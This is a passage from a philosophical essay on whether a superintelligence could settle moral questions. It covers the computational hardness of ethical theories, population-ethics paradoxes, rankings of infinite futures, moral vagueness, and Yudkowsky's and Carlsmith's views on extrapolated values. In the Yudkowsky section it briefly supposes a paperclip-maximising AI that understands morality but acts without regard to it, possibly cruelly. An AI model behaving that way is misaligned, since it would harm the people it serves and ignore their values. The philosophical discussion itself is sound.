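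Duties look easier to compute, because a machine that had stored the right act for every situation would only need to look it up. Stenseke cites work by Lindner and colleagues, who found that the time needed to check a plan against some simple duty-based principles grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, while checking it against utilitarianism is intractable. Kanwal and colleagues point out that rules also shorten the search, because a rule against killing removes every plan that involves killing. But as a planner considers more people and more years, more plans break some rule, until there may be no permissible plan left.

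Someone also has to find the right rules. Stenseke tries the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would like to be treated. A judge who consulted only his own preferences would never send anyone to prison, since he wouldn't want to go there himself. If he consulted everyone's preferences, checking two acts against five preferences for each of 8 billion people would take 80 billion checks. A computer that made a billion checks a second would finish in 80 seconds, so the main difficulty would be finding out what everyone prefers.

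More ambitiously, a machine could look for rules that everyone has reason to follow as long as others do, like stopping at a red light. It can often find one such set of rules efficiently, but finding the set with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard for nearly all the kinds of interaction Papadimitriou and Roughgarden studied. This result affects consequentialists too, because a rule's effects depend on how other people respond to it.

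Stenseke treats virtue ethics as a learning problem, since people develop a good character through experience. He finds tractability problems here too, because a learner may need a huge number of examples, and those examples may be unrepresentative. In the model used by Kanwal and colleagues, a virtuous agent does its computing during training and then acts without calculating. This is very fast, but it depends on new situations being like the old ones. A character formed by dealing with neighbours may be a poor guide to decisions that affect people in a thousand years.

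The theorems hold if the conjecture is true, but people can dispute whether morality requires anyone to solve these problems exactly. A proof that the best inspection schedule is hard to find doesn't show that the ministry does wrong by using a good one.

### The halting-problem argument

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, makes a different argument, which relies on undecidability. It applies to machines that learn their moral principles from data about human behaviour, and it goes roughly as follows:

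1. A moral question asks whether an act has some moral property, such as being permissible, and whether it is consistent with the agent's existing moral commitments.
2. A moral agent must be able to answer such questions in all circumstances and in time to act.
3. When a machine has learned its principles from data, nobody can tell from looking at them how it will behave in a new situation.
4. To be certain that it will always reach an answer, people would need a second machine that could tell whether the first will stop or go on calculating forever.
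5. Turing's result on the halting problem shows that no such checking machine is possible.
6. So nobody can be certain that the learning machine will always decide, and it is not a moral agent.

Passamonti's example is a military drone on its way to destroy enemy aircraft. It is committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. Just before the strike, civilians appear next to the aircraft. The drone starts to reconsider, but if its calculation never ends, it will carry on with its last decision and kill them without having chosen to. Passamonti thinks a human operator or a senior officer would always make a new decision.

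The weak point is step 5. Turing's proof assumes that a perfect checker exists, then constructs a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it won't. This shows that no checker is right about every program, but leaves open whether someone can check a particular drone. Programmers can prove that many programs stop, and the drone's designers could choose one of those. Learning from data needn't prevent this. A typical neural network of fixed size does a fixed number of calculations for each output, so it always produces one, even if nobody knows in advance what it will be.

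The drone also has a deadline, and whether a program will finish within a given number of steps is decidable, because a checker can run it for that many steps and see. The designers could give the drone ten seconds and have it abort the mission if it hasn't decided by then. Passamonti might object that this isn't a genuine moral decision. But the drone would be acting much like an operator who follows a standing order not to fire when in doubt.

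If the argument did work, it might apply to people as well. Nobody can prove that a human operator will always decide in time, and people do sometimes freeze. If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, the halting problem would be as relevant to brains as it is to drones. To exempt people, Passamonti would have to show that they reason in a way no computer can imitate. He also concedes that the drone may well be able to make many of its decisions, and that people just can't be sure of this beforehand. This uncertainty doesn't show that the drone is unable to decide.

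Stenseke discusses a related result, Rice's theorem. Roughly, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. He considers a sceptical analogy, that no moral language can be decidable while people disagree about what moral words mean. This doesn't follow, because two people may disagree about whether "murder" includes euthanasia even though each of their definitions is easy to apply.

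Undecidability matters more directly over the long run. Madani and colleagues proved in 2003 that no algorithm can always find the best plan for an agent that sees only part of its world and cares about an infinite future. The problem is decidable for any finite number of steps, though usually intractable. The theorem therefore wouldn't apply to a government that cared only about the next billion years, but it would apply to Moore's requirement to count effects throughout an infinite future.

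Discounting makes an infinite future easier to compute by giving welfare less weight the later it comes, and Kanwal and colleagues build it into their definition of moral value. With a discount of 1% a year, everything after the first 1,000 years has less than 0.005% of the total weight, so a planner can ignore it and still come very close to the best result. But at that rate, saving one life today would count for more than saving 23,000 lives in 1,000 years.

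### Good plans without a guarantee

These hardness results all concern worst cases, and many concern exact answers. Suppose vaccination teams can visit each village in one of two weeks, and some pairs of villages need the same nurses, so they clash if they are visited in the same week. Finding the schedule with the fewest clashes is NP-hard. But an official could go down the list and put each village in the week where it clashes with fewer of the villages already scheduled. This is quick, and it always avoids at least half of the possible clashes, because it avoids at least half of the new ones at each step. It will often do much better.

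Stenseke concentrates on exact answers because he thinks anyone who accepts an approximation has to say how close is close enough. If the best plan is worth 100 and the approximation only 50, the difference could be thousands of lives. This is a reasonable worry, and for problems like the kindergarten, no fast method can guarantee even half the value of the best plan. But that result rules out only methods that succeed in *every* case. A fast method might still work in nearly all the cases that governments face, and nobody has shown that most moral problems are of the hardest kind.

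Morality may also not require choosing the best option. Many people think that someone who gives generously to a good charity has done enough, even if a better charity exists. Stenseke replies that people would then have to justify the point at which a plan becomes acceptable. That is true, but some standards are much easier to apply than others. With the oracle, a government could check whether a plan saves at least 1,000 lives by asking a single question. It would need to know something about all the alternatives to check whether the plan is within 10% of the best possible. Even with the easier standard, the government might have to search for a long time if very few plans met it.

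Kanwal and colleagues measure a limited reasoner's loss as "moral regret", the value of the best plan minus the value of the plan it chooses. In their invented example, a social media platform wants to reduce polarisation among five users. It can punish only two extremists, or also a third user who connects them to the moderates. The scores are negative, and higher is better.

| Steps considered | Punish the extremists | Also punish the connector |
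| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Infinitely many | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner that looks two steps ahead punishes all three, misses the later backlash and has a regret of about 0.32. One that looks ten steps ahead makes the best choice and has no regret, even though it has calculated only a tiny part of the future. In practice, a planner wouldn't know that ten steps were enough, because measuring regret requires knowing the best plan. The example also assumes that the planner has the right values and knows exactly how the users will react.

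Looking further ahead also takes more computation. In the simplest version of their model, a planner with fixed computing power who tracks twice as many groups and connections can look only about half as far ahead. A superintelligence would have more computing power, and it could gain even more by spotting patterns like the one that reduced 2^100 plans to 400 sums. Stenseke himself expects that machines may do better than people at many tasks that involve ethical decisions.

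A government also doesn't always need the best plan. It could ask the oracle two questions to find out whether paying for the vaccines is better than refusing. It would have to consider the huge number of other plans only if it wanted to know whether paying is the best thing it could possibly do, as Moore thought a duty must be. If a superintelligence found a programme that saved twice as many children at the same cost and was no worse in any other way, the ministers would have good reason to adopt it, even if no machine could ever prove that no better one existed.

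## The view that some moral questions have no consistent or knowable answer

Some philosophers think that even a reasoner that knew every fact, including the whole future, and had unlimited time to calculate could not answer certain moral questions. Principles that nearly everyone finds convincing contradict each other in choices that affect how many people will exist. If the future is infinite, it may be impossible to write down a complete ranking of the ways it could go. Words such as "permissible" have borderline cases, where there may be no answer, or only one that nobody could know.

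### Parfit's mere addition argument

The British philosopher Derek Parfit published the best-known of these contradictions in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An illustration starts with a population, A, of 10 billion people who each have a welfare score of 100. A score of zero means a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

Population A+ adds another 10 billion people with a score of 10 to A, without affecting anyone else. The new people have lives worth living and do no harm, so A+ doesn't seem worse than A. Population B is the same size as A+, but everyone in it scores 60. The average in A+ is 55, and B has no inequality, so B seems better than A+. It seems to follow that B is better than A, although everyone in A is much better off than anyone in B.

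Anyone who accepts these two steps can repeat them. Adding 20 billion people at 6 to B brings the average down to 33, and the result can then be compared with 40 billion people who all score 36. Each round doubles the population, lowers welfare per person by 40% and raises total welfare by 20%.

| Rounds | People (billions) | Welfare of each | Total welfare (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
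| 1 | 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 1,440 |
| 5 | 320 | 7.8 | 2,488 |
| 9 | 5,120 | 1.0 | 5,160 |

After nine rounds there are 5.12 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, and the argument implies that this is better than A. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) quotes his statement of it, which is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

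Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, sets out the contradiction as four claims that cannot all be true. In plain words, they are:

- Adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make a population worse.
- If two populations are the same size, and one has both higher average welfare and more equality, that one is better.
- "Better than" is transitive, so if Z is better than B and B is better than A, then Z is better than A.
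- A is better than any population, however large, whose members all have lives barely worth living.

All the welfare scores in the argument are given at the start, so a superintelligence would have no missing facts to find. It might show that one of the four claims is false, but only by relying on another moral claim.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Perhaps Parfit just chose his principles badly. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has closed off much of this hope by proving a series of theorems from weaker and weaker conditions. Arrhenius (2009), in *One more axiological impossibility theorem*, uses five:

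1. **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
2. **General non-extreme priority.** Raising enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones can make up for a slight loss to one other person, however badly off that person is.
3. **Non-elitism.** Lowering one well-off person's welfare slightly is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to the same level.
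4. **Weak non-sadism.** There is some number of people in misery such that adding them is never better than adding people with lives worth living, no matter how many.
5. **Weak quality addition.** Adding enough people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of people in misery together with any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

No ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions, and familiar theories violate different ones. Maximising total welfare violates weak quality addition. Adding ten billion people at welfare level 100 raises the total by 1,000 billion, but adding ten billion people in misery at −100, along with 2,100 billion people at 1, raises it by 1,100 billion. The second addition therefore counts as better, an implication philosophers call the very repugnant conclusion.

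Maximising average welfare avoids that result but violates weak non-sadism. Suppose ten people already exist at 100. Adding one person at −100 lowers the average to about 82, while adding ten people at 10 lowers it to 55, so by this measure it is better to add the person in misery. A compromise is to subtract a critical level, say 20, from each person's welfare before adding up the total. Thirteen people at 10 then contribute −130 and one person at −100 contributes −120, so by this measure it is again better to add the person in misery.

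The very repugnant conclusion matters because some philosophers escape Parfit's argument by accepting the ordinary repugnant conclusion. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) therefore replaces the ban on the ordinary conclusion with a weaker and more convincing condition, and still proves that no theory satisfies the whole set. According to a table in *Reconstructing Arrhenius*, egalitarian dominance is the only condition that appears in all six theorems, so dropping any other single condition would not avoid them all. Egalitarian dominance is also the condition people are least willing to give up.

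### Which principle to give up

The theorems prove that the conditions are inconsistent, but they leave open whether population questions have a right answer, because one of the conditions may be false. A moral realist can say that people are mistaken about at least one of them and that a better reasoner might discover which. Any right answer would still be hard to believe, because it would reject a condition that seems true.

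*Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) surveys a wide range of replies, including giving future people's welfare less weight, denying that any life has positive welfare, and giving up transitivity. Without transitivity, B can be better than A, and each later population better than the one before, while A is still better than the last. This fits many people's reactions to the separate steps. But a planner who made each improvement in turn would end up with a population that it ranks below the one it started with.

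The theorems also assume that a finite series of slight steps connects an excellent life with one barely worth living. If every series between the two includes a large step, a theory could hold that excellent lives outrank any number of poor ones without breaking the conditions. But it is hard to say where the large step comes, because losing one more pleasant afternoon doesn't seem enough to move a life into an entirely different class.

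Simon Knutsson objects to an assumption behind most of the theorems, that making happy people happier can compensate for someone else's negative welfare. He thinks such trades are immoral and that a satisfactory theory should reject them. For someone with this view, general non-extreme priority is not a reasonable condition, so the theorems pose no problem. But anyone who thinks that giving a billion people wonderful lives could matter more than sparing one person a slightly worse headache will probably want to keep some version of the condition.

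Michael Huemer instead accepts Parfit's conclusion in *In Defence of Repugnance*. He strengthens the argument by making the original people slightly better off when the new ones arrive, raising their welfare from 100 to 101 in the example. A+ would then be better for everyone in A and would also contain 10 billion more good lives, so it is even harder to call it worse. Huemer thinks the intuition against the repugnant conclusion is among the best candidates for revision, partly because people are bad at imagining very large numbers and cannot picture the difference between a trillion worthwhile lives and five trillion.

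In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Stéphane Zuber and a large group of other philosophers and economists argue more modestly that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, which not all of them accept. If they are right, Parfit's argument isn't decisive against maximising total welfare. The very repugnant conclusion is a bigger problem because it involves creating billions of miserable people, but accepting the repugnant conclusion doesn't commit anyone to that.

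Another possibility is that some populations are neither better than one another nor equally good, a view Parfit moved towards late in his life. Suppose A+ is not worse than A, but only because the two cannot be ranked. B is better than A+, but that now shows only that B is not worse than A. The next round shows that 40 billion people at 36 are not worse than B, but they could still be worse than A. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that the population of trillions is worse than A.

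This is an elegant answer to Parfit's argument, but it doesn't refute Arrhenius's theorems. Several of his conditions require one option to be at least as good as another, so someone who says the two can't be ranked is rejecting the condition. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* similarly states that no theory can avoid the repugnant conclusion, or something worse, without violating some very convincing condition.

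### Two endless futures

Every total so far has been finite. If people or other beings go on existing forever, totals may be useless. Economists describe a future like this as an infinite stream, with one number for the welfare of each generation. Suppose 1 is a good life and 0 a neutral one, and compare these futures:

- Odd: (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- Even: (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)
- Sparse: (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, …)

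All three totals are infinite, even though Sparse is Odd with half the good generations removed. Two principles seem helpful. Under the Pareto condition, one stream is better than another if no generation is worse off in it and at least one is better off, so Odd is better than Sparse. Under the anonymity condition, it doesn't matter which generation gets which level of welfare. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and economist, wrote in 1928 that favouring earlier generations came "merely from the weakness of the imagination".

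In an infinite future, these two conditions contradict each other. Odd and Sparse both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so rearranging the generations can turn either stream into the other. Anonymity therefore makes them equally good, but Pareto makes Odd better. Economists usually respond by limiting anonymity to rearrangements that move only finitely many generations. This finite anonymity does not require Odd and Even to be equally good. Lauwers (2009) points out in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* that requiring this takes a stronger condition, which would allow every generation to swap places with its neighbour.

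The familiar ways of comparing streams disagree about Odd and Even. Both have a long-run average of 1/2. If a planner adds up welfare as the generations pass, Odd is ahead by one after each odd-numbered generation, and Even draws level after the next. A planner who discounts later generations, however slightly, will always prefer Odd, because each of its good lives comes one generation sooner. But this reason for choosing Odd is just the preference for earlier generations that Ramsey objected to.

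### A ranking that nobody can write down

A partial solution exists if treating generations equally means only finite anonymity. Svensson (1980) proved in *Equity Among Generations* that some complete rankings of infinite streams satisfy both finite anonymity and the Pareto condition. A ranking is complete if, for any two streams, either one is better or they are equally good.

*Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) sketches the proof. It starts with a partial ranking that places one stream above another whenever rearranging finitely many of its generations would make it better by the Pareto condition. This leaves many pairs unranked, including Odd and Even. A theorem by the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn then guarantees that some complete ranking agrees with all these comparisons and also ranks the remaining pairs.

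Szpilrajn's theorem, however, depends on the axiom of choice, which is the assumption that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to pick one member from each, even if no rule specifies which. Most mathematicians accept this axiom, but a proof that uses it can show that something exists without providing a way to find it.

A planner might hope to give each stream a score, so that better streams always get higher numbers. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that this is impossible if the scores must respect both the Pareto condition and finite anonymity. The idea is that the number line doesn't have enough room:

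1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order. For any real number *s* between 0 and 1, build a stream with a 1 in position *n* if the *n*th fraction is below *s*, and a 0 otherwise.
2. Change the first 0 in that stream to a 1. The new stream is better, so there must be a gap between the two scores.
3. Do the same for a larger number *t*. Infinitely many fractions lie between *s* and *t*, so the stream for *t* has infinitely many extra ones. By finite anonymity, it doesn't matter where the single extra 1 in the stream for *s* goes, so even the improved stream for *s* is worse than the stream for *t*. The gap for *t* therefore lies entirely above the gap for *s*.
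4. So every real number between 0 and 1 needs its own separate gap. But each gap contains at least one fraction, and there are more real numbers than fractions.

A suitable score can exist if the Pareto condition is weakened. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, apply the condition only when no generation is worse off and all but finitely many are better off. They prove that a suitable score then exists unless the possible welfare levels include a set ordered like the integers, with no highest or lowest member. The levels 1, 2, 3 and so on allow such a score, but the full range of numbers between 0 and 1 does not.

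For levels with a lowest value, they construct a score that compares streams first by how many generations are at the lowest level, then by how many are at the next lowest, and so on. If infinitely many generations are at the lowest level, the generations above it don't affect the score. Odd and Even therefore come out equal, which may seem right. But Odd also comes out equal to a stream of all zeros, so giving every second generation a good life would count as no improvement.

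With the full Pareto condition, the obstacle applies to rankings as well as scores. Zame proved that the standard axioms of set theory, even with the axiom of choice, can't be used to show that any explicitly defined ranking satisfies the Pareto condition and finite anonymity. Lauwers reached a similar result by a different method. He showed that, for streams of only zeros and ones, a ranking that satisfies both conditions is either incomplete or has no explicit description. He cites the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who likened proving that something exists without describing it to announcing that a treasure exists without giving its location, and adds that in this case nobody will ever find the treasure.

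Greinecker and Nielsen prove that there is a complete ranking of this kind in which almost no pair of streams is tied. Their paper, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, corrects Zame's paper of the same title, which also claimed that almost all pairs must be tied. Zame's other theorems still hold, so even if such a ranking orders nearly every pair of futures, nobody can say which future in each pair ranks higher.

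This limit would apply to a superintelligence too. Any program it ran would be an explicit description, so it could never prove from the standard axioms that the program ranked every pair of streams and met both conditions. It might add new axioms that allowed a proof, but it would need a reason to believe them, and ethics doesn't obviously provide one.

### Leaving some futures unranked

Both conditions can hold if the ranking doesn't have to be complete. Goodman and Lederman (2024) take this approach in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*. Their version of impartiality requires that if one future is better than another, it remains better after any rearrangement of people that is applied to both futures.

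This condition and Pareto together make a complete ranking impossible, a result Goodman and Lederman credit to the philosopher Amanda Askell. Suppose, for example, that Odd is better than Even. If every generation swaps places with its neighbour, Odd becomes Even and Even becomes Odd, so Even must also be better than Odd, a contradiction. The same reasoning shows that Even can't be better.

Odd and Even can't be equal either. If they were, Even would be better than Sparse, because Odd is better than Sparse. But Even and Sparse have no good generations in common, so some rearrangement of the generations swaps them, and Sparse would then also have to be better than Even, which is a contradiction. The only possibility left is that Odd and Even have no ranking.

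Goodman and Lederman find it plausible that some futures really are incomparable, and they work out how much can still be ranked. Their rule subtracts each person's welfare in one future from their welfare in another and adds up the differences. The second future is at least as good as the first if the sum is zero or more, or infinitely positive, whatever order the people are counted in. For Odd and Even the differences are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and their sum depends on the order, so the rule doesn't rank them. Goodman and Lederman prove that, given one further condition on how rankings combine and finitely many welfare levels in each future, no ranking that satisfies the conditions can compare more pairs than this one.

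The rule can still rank many pairs. If two endless futures differ only in that 1,000 children each gain 60 years of good life in one of them, the differences add up to 60,000 years in any order, so that future is better. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024) surveys other results of this kind, including core rankings that any ranking with certain desirable properties must be compatible with.

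The effects of real acts may be harder to add up. If Greaves is right that small delays change who is born from then on, paying for vaccines and refusing them would lead to futures that differ for infinitely many people. Some would be better off and others worse off, and the total might depend on the order in which the gains and losses are added. A government could instead compare each later generation's *expected* welfare. If the distant effects are as symmetrical as they are for the old lady crossing the road, those differences are zero, and only the effects on the children are left to compare. This won't work for population growth, where the effects aren't symmetrical.

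This problem doesn't arise if history ends. After a billion generations, for example, Odd and Even would each have had exactly 500 million good ones. But a planner who gives even a tiny probability to an endless future can't ignore the problem, because any chance above zero of an infinite total has an infinite expected value.

### Borderline cases

Some moral questions are difficult even when they involve only a few people and a short period of time. Suppose a doctor could relieve a patient's severe pain at once but has paperwork to finish. It is permissible to make the patient wait one minute but wrong to make them wait ten hours. It seems absurd that a single extra minute could turn a permissible delay into a wrong one. But if no single minute ever does, a ten-hour delay must be permissible too.

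One response is that there is a last permissible minute, but nobody can know which it is. Roy Sorensen, a philosopher who thinks that vague words have sharp but hidden boundaries, argues in *Unknowable Obligations* (1995) that people can have duties they can't know about. He describes someone facing two buttons they can't tell apart, one that will save the city of Greensboro and one that will destroy it. The person ought to press the button that saves the city. This is an objective ought, like Jill's duty to prescribe the cure, and a reasoner with all the facts would know which button to press. The doctor's case has no such missing fact. Someone could know exactly how long the patient has waited and how much it hurts, and still not know whether the 47th minute is permissible.

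Timothy Williamson, who holds the same general view of vagueness, explains this ignorance by pointing out that the boundary depends on how people use the word. If they had used "permissible" slightly differently, the boundary might have been at minute 46, and someone who now correctly believes that minute 47 is permissible would probably have believed it anyway. The belief is true by luck, so it isn't knowledge. This explanation relies partly on people's limited ability to notice small differences. A superintelligence that tracked every use of the word might do better, unless there is no discoverable rule for deriving the boundary from usage.

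Miriam Schoenfield, in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2016), argues by ruling out other explanations that moral realists should locate moral vagueness in the moral facts. Many philosophers think vagueness is a feature of language. People have never settled exactly how tall "tall" is, so the word could stand for many slightly different heights. But a robust realist thinks that two societies with different standards for "wrong" are disagreeing about the same property. If so, "wrong" picks out that property however people use the word, and its vagueness can't come from people failing to settle what it means.

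The same point undermines Williamson's explanation. If the meaning of "wrong" doesn't shift with small changes in usage, such changes can't explain why nobody knows where the boundary is. Schoenfield concludes that if robust realism is true, there is sometimes no fact about whether an act is permissible. Even a superintelligence that knew everything about the 47th minute might then have no answer to give.

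Her argument is conditional, and each side can resist it. An anti-realist can maintain that vagueness comes from language, and say that the hospital may set a limit of 20 minutes without having discovered anything. (Anti-realists still face other sources of indeterminacy, since moral answers that depend on people's reflection may differ from person to person.) A realist can insist that the boundary is sharp but that nobody can detect it. That seems possible, since realists already allow that everyone could be wrong about a moral fact. But it would be strange for the delay to become wrong at an exact minute if nothing explains why it is that minute.

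For someone deciding whether a superintelligence could help, the difference between Sorensen and Schoenfield is small in practice. On both views, more information would never resolve the doctor's question about minute 47. If a superintelligence gave a confident answer anyway, Sorensen's view implies that it would be guessing and might be right, whereas Schoenfield's implies that there would be no right answer to guess.

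### Everyday verdicts

Sorensen and Schoenfield can both say that a one-minute delay is permissible and a ten-hour delay is wrong, because a blurred or hidden boundary doesn't cast doubt on cases far from it. Similarly, we can see that a man with no hair is bald without knowing where baldness begins.

Arrhenius's theorems leave even more moral questions unaffected, because the contradiction appears only when a theory also has to rank populations of different sizes. Suppose an operation restores the sight of 1,000 elderly patients without changing how many people live now or later. If it raises their welfare and makes nobody else worse off, total and average welfare both rise. When the size of a finite population stays the same, total and average welfare always rank outcomes in the same order. Theories that give extra weight to the worse off may imply that different people should get scarce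 treatment, but they also favor an operation that helps some people and harms nobody.

Rival theories can also agree when population size does change. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics?* raises the possibility that, given the facts about the climate, every theory of population recommends the same policy. The paradoxes would then remain unsolved but wouldn't affect that decision. Whether the theories agree depends on the forecasts. If a policy makes future people better off and doesn't reduce their number, the total and average views both favour it. The vaccination programme is a harder case because it raised the total but lowered the average.

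The theorems about populations and infinite streams are also about ranking outcomes, and many moral judgements don't depend on such a ranking. Someone who thinks the surgeon must not kill one patient to save five doesn't need to know whether A is better than B. The same is true of someone who believes it is wrong to torture a person for fun, although a consequentialist who believes this still has to answer Lenman's argument.

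## The view that moral answers depend on who reflects and how

Eliezer Yudkowsky used to believe that any superintelligence would automatically do what is right, because it would understand right and wrong better than people do. *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how he began to change his mind. In 1997 he knew that a superintelligence might find no reason to do anything in particular, but he thought he could ignore this possibility. If life had no meaning, he reasoned, no choice would be better than any other, so people deciding what to build could assume that life had meaning.

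Three years later it occurred to him that some people would prefer a superintelligence not to kill them even if life had no meaning. He could answer that if nothing is right, then respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But he didn't want to mislead his funder, who presumably wanted to stay alive. So he tried to design a fallback morality for the machine, which meant specifying how a program would tell good outcomes from bad ones. He could no longer treat rightness as something a clever enough mind would just notice. He now thinks his mistake was to assume that "right" means "supported by an argument that would persuade any mind".

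### Where the procedure comes from

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky explains his eventual view by describing a simple planning program whose only job is to save a child from a train. The program searches forward from its available actions and backward from outcomes in which the child lives. Working backward, it labels stopping the train, then the switch that stops the train, the string that flips the switch and the button that pulls the string. When the two searches meet, the program presses the button.

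Yudkowsky thinks human moral judgement is a vastly more complicated version of this. People can explain why they should press the button and flip the switch, but they have no further explanation for why the child should live, because the label has to start somewhere. More computing power would help the program find ways to save the child, but it would never lead the program to pursue justice as well, because the search never starts a new label.

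A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would be in the same position. It could study every moral argument and predict whom each would persuade, without acting on any of them. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky denies that there is a moral principle every AI must eventually reach, and adds that no series of justifications could persuade a mind that starts with nothing.

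This is a strong argument against expecting every superintelligence to do what is right, but a weaker one against expecting a superintelligence to find out what is right. A moral realist can say that the paperclip machine would learn that cruelty is wrong and be cruel anyway, as some people are. To answer the realist, Yudkowsky needs a further claim about what "right" means.

### A fixed question

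He claims that when people ask whether something is right, they are really asking a very long question. It includes whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and many other concerns. It also includes any arguments that would change people's minds if they heard them. Nobody can write the whole question down, because it is enormous and people use it without being able to inspect it.

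*Morality as Fixed Computation* illustrates this with two calculators. When someone presses 2 + 3, one calculator works out what 2 + 3 is, while the other works out what it will itself display, so any answer it displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks people who reason about morality are like the first calculator. He thinks that if a pill made him want to kill people, killing them would still be wrong, because the pill wouldn't change the question that "right" stands for. On this view, even the paperclip machine could find out what is right by studying people, but it would have no reason to act on the answer.

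In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord asked where the question comes from. If it comes from what a person would want after hearing all the best arguments, and that person's preferences then change, Ord wanted to know whether they now mean something different by "should" or were mistaken before or after the change. Yudkowsky's view partly answers this, because he thinks the question itself determines what counts as an argument. A good argument can therefore correct someone, while a pill that changes their preferences only damages them. This distinction works for pills, but it is less clear how it applies to a religious upbringing or ten years in the army.

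People might also be asking different questions. Yudkowsky expects these questions to overlap a lot because human brains are so similar. If three people find a pie, all three will think of dividing it equally. But if one of them is a psychopath who demands the whole pie, the others may have to settle the matter by bargaining or politics, which Yudkowsky says isn't the same as agreeing on values. He doesn't expect agreement among all possible minds.

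### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way for a superintelligence to act on human values that nobody can write down. It would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

In the simplest case, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in an obvious sense he wants box B. In a harder case, Fred plans to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

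The further the machine has to extrapolate, the less certain the result. Yudkowsky suggests three measures of this:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable a person's later wishes are. Someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is how far the wishes contradict themselves, as when someone wants a banana only if they haven't got one.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the wishes to the person as they are now.

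All three are reasons for the machine to do less. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify protecting the cheesecake that already exists, but not pressing people to fill their lives with it. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should stop and call a programmer.

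This caution makes the proposal safer, but also less able to settle disputes. For the vaccination programme, half of humanity might end up wanting the largest total welfare and the other half the highest average. The machine would then have no agreed wish to act on. Yudkowsky also says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so someone has to decide how to weigh strength against numbers before the machine starts.

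Yudkowsky wanted humanity to be able to revise such decisions. The programmers would supply a first definition of what people would want, and the machine would use it to work out which definition people would prefer. He acknowledged that different first definitions might lead to different final ones, each preferred when judged by its own standard, or that they might all lead to the same one.

### Choosing a way to reflect

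Some version of this view was the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's best guess about ethics when he began to examine its problems in *On the limits of idealized values*. He calls it idealising subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable for a person if, *and because*, that person would value it after some ideal process of reflection. The word "because" separates the view from realism. A realist could agree that perfect reasoners would all value justice, but would say they value it because they have noticed that it is good.

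The view is attractive partly because it lets people be wrong about their own values. Someone who devotes himself to the happiness of his puppy is making a mistake if the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. But knowing more facts helps less when a person's own desires conflict. A woman might know the relevant facts and still want her colleague to suffer, while wishing she didn't want this. Most versions of the view say that her ideal self would keep the wish and lose the cruel desire, but Carlsmith asks what gives the wish priority, since both are just desires.

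Carlsmith also doubts that people would recognise their fully informed selves. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in complicated patterns that probably aren't conscious. The giant self can't explain what is good about the patterns, but it tells him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By assumption, he would agree if he became this being. But he might also come to agree with a novel that turns its readers into egoists, even if it contained no false statements or bad logic. He couldn't tell from his later agreement whether he had learned something or gone wrong.

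So the view has to say which ways of reflecting count, and Carlsmith finds trouble wherever he looks for the answer:

- The facts about the world don't seem to supply it. They don't say how much weight to give a simple theory against a strong intuition, or whether to reflect calmly or with feeling.
- A person's present opinions about how to reflect may conflict. If those opinions have the final say, the person also can't be wrong about them, even if they amount to ignoring new evidence.
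- A person could use whatever process they would choose after reflecting ideally, but this is circular, like electing a voting system by using the best voting system.

Requiring that people approve of the process after going through it doesn't help much, because someone whom a cult has brainwashed into loving paperclips may look back on the brainwashing as the day he learned the truth. Adding more time and more copies of the person doesn't solve the problem either. If ten copies thinking for a thousand years are reliable, a hundred copies thinking for a million years seem better, and there is no obvious place to stop.

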